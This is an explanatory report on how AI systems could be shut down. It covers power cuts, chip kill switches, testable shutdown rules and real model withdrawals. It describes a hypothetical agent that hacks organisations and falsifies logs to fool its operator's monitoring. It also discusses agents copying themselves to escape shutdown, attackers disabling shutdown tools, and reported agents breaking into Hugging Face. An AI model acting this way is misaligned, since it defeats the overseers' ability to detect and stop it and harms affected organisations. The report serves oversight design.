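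Nobody was trying to stop an AI system in any of these cases. A government that was trying to do so could also block fuel deliveries, but the fuel already on site might keep the machines running long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. To stop the machines sooner, someone has to go into the building and switch off the generators and batteries as well. That person normally works for the data centre's operator, and if the operator were willing to help, the government wouldn't need to involve the electricity company.

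Some new sites won't depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. The closest equivalent to unplugging these sites would be shutting off the gas pipeline, and even that might not stop them. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators.

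Electricity policy may push more companies to generate their own power. PJM wants to cut power to large new data centres first during shortages unless they bring their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. This is a reasonable way to keep homes supplied, but it also gives companies a reason to install equipment that makes cutting grid power ineffective as a way to stop an AI system.

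### A licensed agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in an intermediate case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that people can identify. In a civilisational emergency, officials might disregard the legal and organisational obstacles. In the paper's example of an intermediate case, the developer can't stop the model even though its weights are private.

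A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a powerful model for private use. It trains its copy further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, which many companies share. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

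Monitoring fails first, because the agent controls what the monitors see. Revoking credentials fails next, because the agent has been creating new ones under the firm's verified billing relationship. The new credentials look like part of ordinary business, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Someone then calls the developer, which can close every account on its own model service, but this agent doesn't use that service. Its weights are on the firm's leased machines. The developer could cancel the firm's licence, but the licence only governs what the firm may build and sell, so the agent would keep running.

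The firm could switch off the leased machines once it believed the warning. If it doesn't, or if the agent has taken over its administrators' accounts, the building's operator can disconnect the machines. But the operator's only evidence is an alarming phone call about a paying tenant whose own records look normal. A court order could eventually settle the matter, though Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the delay could give a rogue agent time to copy itself.

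The developer could have avoided some of this by licensing the weights in encrypted form, with a key that expires unless the developer renews it. The firm would then have to accept that the developer could shut down its product, whether deliberately or through a fault. It isn't clear that any of the shutdown bills would have required this. SB 1047 didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, and a mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn enough to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act.

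Colgan and colleagues reject the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Under that assumption, six safeguards that each failed one time in ten would all fail together only once in a million emergencies. They argue that a capable system could falsify the monitoring, compromise the computers that would carry out a shutdown order, and deceive or coerce the people who would give it, so a single cause could produce several failures. This argument applies mainly to safeguards that run on software. An agent could defeat a circuit breaker in a locked room only by getting to the people with the key.

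The Brown analysis is limited to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. It acknowledges that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down other people's copies. It can shut down its own hosted service, remove the download page and release a safer version, but anyone who downloaded the original can keep running it without connecting to the developer.

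Suppose ten thousand people have downloaded a model by the time someone finds that it readily helps write malware. The developer can't count the copies, because anyone with the file can duplicate it. Some copies may be running at large cloud companies, which could stop them if they knew which customers were running them. Others may be on a small firm's server or a home computer.

Stopping the model everywhere is no longer realistic, so responders have to focus on particular harmful uses. They can still revoke credentials, switch off rented servers or disconnect a building, as they would for any other harmful program. But they can't use an order to the developer, which most shutdown proposals rely on.

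A law can deal with this by exempting copies outside the developer's control, as SB 1047 did, and accepting that a published model has no general off switch. Or it can apply before publication and make the developer show that the model is safe enough not to need one. A rule that required developers to stop all copies within ten minutes, with no exemption, would in practice ban publishing weights. Some legislators may want that, but they should say so instead of leaving it as a side effect of a shutdown clause.

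### Switches inside chips

A switch built into AI chips could stop copies of a system that its developer doesn't control, including stolen and published ones, if they ran on chips with the switch. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid "operating license", whose keys data centres would have to renew periodically. RAND researchers have proposed a similar scheme, offline licensing. They also described a narrower scheme that would let companies export small groups of chips while making it harder for buyers to combine them into a supercomputer. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes these proposals and argues against them.

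Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, described a much faster version to Hall, in which each data centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. If licence keys lasted a month, a rogue agent could keep using a chip for up to a month after the authorities decided not to renew its key. With a message every minute, the chip would stop almost immediately, but every other chip in the scheme would also stop if the sender broke down for a few minutes.

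A chip kill switch is also imprecise because it stops everything running on the chip. If a hospital were using the same machine as a rogue agent, the hospital would lose service too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists chip kill switches alongside limits on the connections between chips and methods for classifying a data centre's work from external measurements. Better classification could help the authorities decide which machines to target, although recognising a single agent from outside the building would be much harder than recognising a large training run.

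Versions of the licensing technology already exist in 2026. But according to Axios, CNAS says that today's systems would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that every new chip includes the mechanism. Many chips already in data centres might never have it unless a software update could add it.

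Some attackers might want to disable the switch so that their chips kept running, while others might want to trigger it to shut chips down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists tamper resistance among the open challenges, and warns that attackers could include governments and could work on the chips physically. It also says that the mechanism must not leak the chip owner's data, and that the variety of chip designs and networks complicates the work further.

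Other attackers would want to trigger the switch. Anyone who took over the licensing authority's systems could turn off a large part of a country's AI computing, including any that its hospitals and power companies relied on. An owner could defeat a conventional kill signal by blocking it, but a chip in Nitzberg's design shuts down if its keep-alive messages are blocked. This also makes the design more exposed to sabotage, because an attacker only has to interrupt the messages.

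Legislators have been wary of these risks. The draft Chip Security Act, a US bill about AI chips for data centres, avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would prohibit any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip's functions without due process.

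## How can a one-line shutdown requirement be made testable?

Most of the proposed shutdown rules come down to one sentence: the developer must maintain a technical capability to shut down the model. A developer could comply by showing an inspector a button. To find out whether the button works, the inspector would need a longer rule, perhaps like this one:

A one-line shutdown requirement can be tested if it is split into specific conditions. The developer must keep a current list of every running copy of the model and every credential its agents hold. A named person with the authority and the means to order a stop must be on duty at all hours. The order must come within an hour of the first warning sign, and the last copy must stop within ten minutes of the order. Services that depend on the model must switch to a fallback that the developer has tested. The developer must run a full shutdown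 drill every month and after every major change. The shutdown must work even if the model, or someone misusing it, tries to prevent the shutdown. An outside examiner must get records showing when each step happened.

The numbers are examples. Each line makes the rule harder to meet with paperwork alone, but a developer could still meet most of the lines on paper and fail in an emergency. Stockbrokers have already dealt with a similar rule.

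### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The final US market access rule (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010) applies to brokers whose computers send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order looks like a mistake or exceeds a preset limit. With few exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

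The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, explains how it happened. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so when trading opened on August 1, orders sent to the eighth server switched the old code on again.

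The old code was designed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter the code used to do this and never retested the code. The server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had controls at several earlier points in its system, but it had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect it from the market. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

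Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient to comply. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and the SEC later fined Knight $12 million.

Among other things, Knight lacked a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. The SEC thought such a procedure could have prevented the whole event. So a checklist item might have saved the firm, provided it was the right item and someone carried it out.

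Brokers still break the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that exempt some types of orders from their controls or rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

### Which copies and which credentials

A developer probably has a good list of the machines that serve its paying customers. Its records may be worse for model copies that researchers are testing or a cloud company hosts under licence, and for passwords that agents have created for themselves. A shutdown tool that works from the list will miss any copy that isn't on it. Knight had a similar gap in its records, since everyone believed that all eight servers had the new software when the eighth did not.

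An inspector can test whether the list is complete by picking machines at random in the data centre, or charges at random from the cloud bill, and checking whether the list includes them. This is better than picking entries from the list and checking that each machine exists, which can't reveal machines the list omits. Credentials are harder to check because an agent can create one on a service that the developer has never used.

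The list also has to be detailed enough that one agent can be stopped without stopping all the others. This is often impossible in products already on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected the public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents) could act on their own but had no documented stop. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Users of two of the browser agents, Browser Use's and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene between giving a task and getting the result.

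These figures describe what companies wrote about their products, since the researchers did not test any of the stop buttons. Some agents may have a working stop button that the company didn't document, and some of the documented ones may not work. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. For 12 of the 30 agents, the survey also found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit, so the owner might not know that there was anything to stop.

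Some customers now ask for stop clauses in their contracts with AI vendors. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that they do so because they can't unplug a system that runs on someone else's machines. But a clause saying that the vendor can stop the system has the same weakness as the one-line law. A customer who wants to test that claim should ask how many of its agents the vendor can list, and whether the vendor can stop just one.

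### Who can order the stop

A company can meet a requirement to name someone responsible for shutdown without ensuring that the person can act quickly in an emergency. They may be asleep, lack the login, or want to ask the chief executive before interrupting a service that earns millions of dollars a day. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

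The authority to restart a system matters because pressure to resume service begins as soon as it shuts down. Brokers face a similar problem when an automatic limit holds up an order and a trader wants to release it. FINRA's recommended practices include training traders on when to release such orders.

Requiring two people to agree to a shutdown makes both mistaken and necessary shutdowns less likely. If two managers are on call and each independently fails to answer one time in ten, both will answer only 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single manager.

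- If either of two managers can order a stop, nobody gives the order 1 time in 100.
- If two managers must both agree, the order fails 19 times in 100.
- If any two of three managers are enough, it fails about 3 times in 100.

Engineers who design industrial shutdown systems also have to choose how many sensors must detect a problem before the system shuts down, and two out of three is a common compromise. Requiring two of three managers to agree on a shutdown would suit an AI developer too, if the three don't all depend on the same phone system.

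The person on duty also needs to know what counts as an emergency. When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't show limits, so staff had to know them already. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, the manager on duty has to decide alone whether an odd log entry justifies cutting off every customer.

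### How long a stop takes

A system stays out of control for as long as it takes to detect the problem, decide to stop, and carry out the stop. Suppose these steps take six hours, two hours and five minutes. A switch that worked instantly would save five of the 485 minutes, or about 1 percent.

| Improvement | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 h 5 min | — |
| The switch works instantly | 8 h | 1% |
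| The decision takes 30 minutes | 6 h 35 min | 19% |
| Detection takes 30 minutes | 2 h 35 min | 68% |
| Detection and decision each take 30 minutes | 1 h 5 min | 87% |

The last row matches targets that OpenAI has set itself. The company allows its monitoring system 30 minutes to produce an alert after concerning activity reaches it, then gives staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These are numerical performance requirements, which none of the proposed laws contain. An hour is still slow, though, given that Knight's entire disaster took 45 minutes.

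The result depends heavily on when the clock starts. OpenAI's clock starts when the activity reaches the monitor, but its monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, so the clock would never have started. If it had started at the first sign that any employee noticed, detection and decision together would have taken more than seven weeks. OpenAI says that an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. The company rebuilt the affected software in early July without understanding the wider problem, and the alert that led it to begin stopping the runs came on July 19.

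Knight also had an early warning. From about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, well before trading opened at 9:30, its systems began sending staff automatic emails about an error involving the old code. They sent 97 in all. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them. A drill that starts with a manager saying "stop" doesn't test whether staff notice a warning and act on it, so a developer could pass the drill in ten minutes every month and still take weeks to respond to a real incident.

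The requirement also needs to define when a shutdown is complete. If a developer has 10,000 copies running and 99.9 percent of them stop within a minute, ten are still running. The requirement should therefore limit the time until the last copy stops, rather than the average time.

A faster switch becomes worthwhile once the steps before it are fast. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers are working on stops that don't wait for a person. Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that the process still depends on people for now. If a monitor detected a problem in one minute and triggered the stop automatically, a five-minute execution would take up five of the six minutes.

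Knight already had a control like this, which automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it hadn't connected a similar one to the router. The drawback of automatic shutdown is false alarms, which could cut off customers many times for every real emergency. OpenAI plans to reserve fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which seems sensible, though the monitor then has to classify severity correctly.

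The sum measures time, but harm may not grow in proportion to time. Knight lost money at a fairly steady rate, but an agent that steals a password may do most of its damage in the first minute. If an agent copies itself, most of the damage may come in the last minute before shutdown.

### What the stop leaves behind

When Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had $3.15 billion of short positions, meaning shares it had sold without owning them. The $460 million loss came from these positions. Stopping the router kept the loss from growing but didn't undo the trades.

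Industrial engineers deal with this by defining a safe state for each piece of equipment. If the power fails, springs might close a fuel valve and open a cooling valve. For an AI system, the specification would have to say what happens to half-finished work, to rented servers and scheduled tasks, and to the customers who depend on the model. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, and has deleted half the old records but not yet checked the new ones. If the developer stops all inference at that point, it meets its deadline but leaves the company with two incomplete databases.

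The usual fallback is to return to an earlier version, which is one of the milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. Knight's engineers tried this by removing the new software, and it made things worse because the earlier version contained the fault. A fallback can have its own faults, so a drill that doesn't switch customers over to it leaves part of the plan untested.

Companies that use AI have to do some of this planning themselves, because a developer can't know what every customer's agents are doing. Bhargava advises them to decide in advance when to slow an AI system down and when to turn it off, so they can limit the risk without crippling a technology they have paid for.

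### Drills and the probability of failure

A shutdown system can sit unused for years, and a fault in it may show only when someone needs it. Chemical plants and refineries have the same problem. A typical emergency system there has a pressure sensor, a valve, and a controller that closes the valve when the pressure is too high. If the valve rusts open, the plant runs normally until the pressure gets too high and the valve fails to close.

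Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) turn this risk into a number. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries, such as oil and chemicals. The number is the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD, the chance that the system doesn't work when an emergency calls for it. The standards sort systems that act only rarely into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, gives the ranges:

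| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A SIL 1 system may fail in up to one emergency in ten, and a SIL 3 system in fewer than one in a thousand. To find hidden faults before an emergency does, plant staff carry out proof tests, in which they make the system act and check that it worked. For a single system, a simple approximation links the tests to the probability:

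> PFD = (rate of hidden dangerous faults) × (test interval) / 2

A fault can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. Multiplying the fault rate by half the interval gives the share of time during which the system is broken without anyone knowing. If emergencies come at random moments, this is also the chance that the system is broken when one occurs.

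A shutdown system that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years, has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 if it is tested yearly. That is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing the same equipment monthly lowers the PFD to 0.02 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.0008, which is in the SIL 3 range. But a plant couldn't claim SIL 3 on that number alone. ABB, which sells such systems, explains that the evidence must also cover the system's architecture and how well its makers guard against design errors.

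The formula is accurate only if every test would reveal every fault. Suppose the monthly drill covers only the copies that serve customers, and one hidden fault in ten affects the other copies. If those faults build up for five years, they add 0.1 × 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 0.005 to the PFD. The total is then nearly 0.006, about seven times what the developer thinks it has achieved. A full test once a year would remove most of the difference.

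For AI, the main difficulty is estimating the fault rate. Valve makers can estimate it from the records of thousands of valves in many plants. Nobody has comparable records for AI shutdown systems. Software also doesn't wear out as valves do, and its faults mostly enter when someone changes it, as Knight Capital's did. A developer could try to measure the probability of failure on demand directly from drills, but it would need about 300 in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true figure was below 0.01. At one drill a month, that would take 25 years, and the developer would have replaced the system many times by then.

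Drills are still useful because they find faults, even if they can't certify a reliability figure. IEC (2003), an earlier edition of the guide to IEC 61511, covers changes to a safety system separately from routine proof testing. AI developers change their software often, so a drill after each major change may be more useful than a monthly one.

Full drills disrupt service. Twelve ten-minute shutdowns a year would add up to two hours of downtime, which customers could probably tolerate, though restarting thousands of machines might take much longer than stopping them. Plant operators have similar worries, because interrupting a live process can be dangerous. A developer could reduce the disruption by drilling one region at a time, but this would miss faults that appear only when everything stops together.

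Drills can also cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using made-up data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system and adding an item to its disaster-recovery checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

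The exercises that governments and researchers have described so far mostly concern decisions. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on RAND exercises in which participants acted out a meeting of senior US security officials during a robot insurgency. One of the participants' three priorities was to have a detailed response plan before such a crisis began. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, compared with the large amount on preventing this.

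China may have a head start on assigning responsibilities. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a national emergency-management system, in place since the early 2000s, that defines who does what, and argues that it could be a foundation for handling AI risks. Such exercises and plans would have helped at Knight, where nobody had told staff when to disconnect. But officials can rehearse a shutdown order flawlessly without testing whether the AI systems would shut down.

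### When the fault is an adversary

The PFD formula works only when faults and emergencies are unrelated. Whether a valve rusts shut, for example, doesn't depend on whether the pressure is about to rise. But an attacker, whether a person misusing a model or an agent pursuing a goal of its own, can disable the shutdown system first and then cause the emergency. The chance that the system is broken when someone needs it then approaches 1, even if it passed a drill an hour earlier. More frequent tests barely help, and an attacker that can recognise a drill may leave the system alone until the drill is over.

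Faults that affect both switches at once limit how much a second switch helps, even without an attacker. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the formula for two systems, either of which can stop the process. With the same 0.02 faults a year and yearly tests, two independent switches would both be broken in about one emergency in 7,500. If 10 percent of faults affect both at once, the figure rises to about one in 900. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from what the switches share, such as a login system or a software library. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a Norwegian handbook, includes a model for these common-cause failures. No handbook can supply the right percentage for attacks, because an attacker would look for the shared part and target it.

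Knight's failure had a common cause, though no attacker was involved. Its main risk monitor fell behind when trading was heavy, so the flood of mistaken orders also made the monitor's reports inaccurate. Common causes can be worse with AI agents. On July 19, the day OpenAI began stopping the runs, its agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. OpenAI could still stop them, but if it had kept its shutdown tool on that cluster, under the same administrator accounts, the agents might have been able to disable the tool.

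A developer might meet a simple independence requirement by buying a second shutdown tool and installing it on the same network. A better specification would list everything the stop depends on, including accounts, machines, network connections and people, and forbid the model's agents from accessing any of it. The developer would then have to test this in some of the drills by giving security specialists the same access the agents have and asking them to prevent the shutdown. If they succeed, the developer fails the drill, however quickly the copies would otherwise have stopped.

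Detection has to be independent too. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations. The monitors also examine the model's actions and internal activity, which should make them harder to fool.

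### Evidence that an outsider can check

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the certificate that the market access rule required. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that Knight's controls did comply. This was an honest drafting mistake, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar one without noticing it. They all believed that Knight complied, so correct wording would probably not have changed anything, and a signature was weak evidence of compliance with either wording.

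Stronger evidence would let someone outside the company work out the times independently. In August 2026, Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI when the test behind the Hugging Face breach began, when the agent first tried to get around security, when it reached the internet and Hugging Face's systems, and when OpenAI found out (Rep. Casar's office (2026)). An outsider could use those answers to calculate how long detection took. Casar also asked OpenAI to publish its logs.

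OpenAI replied by pointing to its own reports and presentations, and to investigations by the outside groups METR and Redwood Research, but it did not release the logs. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter calling the response "insufficient". OpenAI has had a public timeline since August that answers many of the questions to the nearest day, but readers have to trust that it's complete. The company may have good reasons for withholding the logs, because a record of a successful break-in can help someone carry out another. Giving the logs to an examiner bound to secrecy would address that concern.

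During a drill, an examiner could collect some evidence without the developer's help by sending the model a question every second from outside and noting when the answers stop. The cloud provider's usage records could confirm when the rented machines went idle. The examiner should also record what the drill covered. FINRA has found brokers that kept no list of the systems and controls examined in their yearly reviews, which makes it impossible to tell a thorough review from a quick one.

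An outside examiner can query only the copies of a model that serve the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an outside examiner would have seen nothing unusual while they were active and no change when OpenAI stopped them. To time that kind of shutdown, the examiner has to be inside the company, with access to both the machines and the list of them.

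## What happened when companies withdrew models already in use?

The public can see when a company withdraws a popular model, unlike most shutdown drills. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from customers worldwide about three and a half hours after receiving a written government order. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to undo a bad update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, then brought it back within days because users protested.

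These shutdowns were easy because each company was withdrawing its own product, its business partners cooperated, and the model did nothing to prevent it. In an emergency, a model or someone misusing it might try to prevent the shutdown, so the times below are closer to a best case than a forecast.

### How quickly Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

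The government's order came that Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived, and eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* gives the approximate time of an earlier phone call from the White House. The other times come from companies' notices to customers, as copied in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

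| Eastern time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 p.m. | The White House phones Anthropic | — |
| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells its customers | 4 h 5 min |
| 4:25 a.m., June 13 | Netlify, a web hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

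These are the times of the announcements, and the last request may have gone through somewhat earlier or later. They also don't show how much of the time Anthropic spent deciding what to do and how much its engineers spent doing it. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. If that deadline ran from the phone call, it passed nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile arguing to senior officials that the bypass was narrow. The written order came more than halfway through the period between the call and the suspension.

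Anthropic ended user access but did none of the other three things that people call shutdown. It kept the weights. The order left Anthropic's American employees free to use the models, and Anthropic did not say in its statement whether they did.

### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

The directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

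Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export (a "deemed export"). Checking passports at login would have solved only part of the problem, because many people reach a model without logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, notes that the restriction could also cover requests that internal tools, autonomous agents and other software send through the model's API.

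Suppose an American company has built Fable 5 into a sales tool that 300 employees use. The tool sends all requests to Anthropic under one digital key, so Anthropic can see which company sent a request but not which employee. To cut off only the foreign nationals, Anthropic would need the company to identify them and block them inside the tool, and it would need every other business customer to do the same that evening.

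Anthropic could be selective in other ways. It left all its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was straightforward because each API request specifies a model. After the government approved Mythos 5 on June 26 for a set of US organisations, Anthropic restored it for them while Fable 5 was still offline for everyone. This was probably easier because only a small number of known partners had ever had access to Mythos 5.

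A developer can therefore block one model or one customer fairly easily, because its systems already sort requests by model and customer. To sort them by nationality or purpose, it has to collect that information beforehand. Anthropic's published plans after the episode include a shared scale for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is, round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses, and earlier government access to new models. They don't include a way to verify nationality, so a second order like the first would probably have the same result.

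### Copies on other companies' platforms

Many customers used Fable 5 through other companies' services, so Anthropic's suspension had to cover those services too. AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The request suggests that Anthropic either couldn't revoke that access itself or preferred that AWS do it.

GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, and apologised for the disruption. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many different models, also cut off access for all users. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told them it did not know "if or when" access would return.

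All of these companies complied voluntarily with Anthropic or the government, within hours as far as the notices show. They were large, well-known businesses with staff on duty on a Friday night, and none had a reason to hide a copy. A smaller firm running its own licensed copy might not have complied as quickly.

The status notices are imperfect evidence of what was running. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back, perhaps because it decided the notice was no longer needed. An inspector who relied on status pages could have concluded that the model was available again.

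### How access returned

Press accounts give both June 30 and July 1 as the end of the episode, because the legal restriction ended the day before the service resumed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated June 30 that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for deemed exports (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide on July 1, 19 days after withdrawing it.

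GitHub re-enabled the model in Copilot that day too. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. But Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* reports that one of Amazon's connections to the model still gave an error in every region tested, with the message that Fable 5 "does not exist".

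Anthropic could restore the service the day after it got permission because it still had the weights. Being able to restore a model is useful if a shutdown turns out to be a false alarm, and it should make people more willing to order a shutdown. But the model was as capable on July 1 as it had been on June 12. The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time.

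The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the returned model was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. Businesses that had tested Fable 5 in early June had good reason to test it again in July.

### GPT-4o: one rollback and two removals

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took longer than Anthropic's withdrawal, partly because OpenAI kept the service available to everyone. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should.

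OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a two-stage response. Late Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on April 29. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* also record the reversal on April 29.

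At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Refusing all their requests would have been simpler than moving them to a different version. A legal time limit should therefore specify whether it applies to cutting off access or to replacing the model. A developer that has to stop a model within ten minutes may need to cut everyone off first and restore the earlier version afterwards.

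OpenAI took longer to notice the problem and decide to withdraw the update than to carry out the rollback. The rollback began four days after the release started on April 24. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. In a milder case that June, OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

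OpenAI removed GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it began releasing GPT-5. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and its existing conversations switched to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

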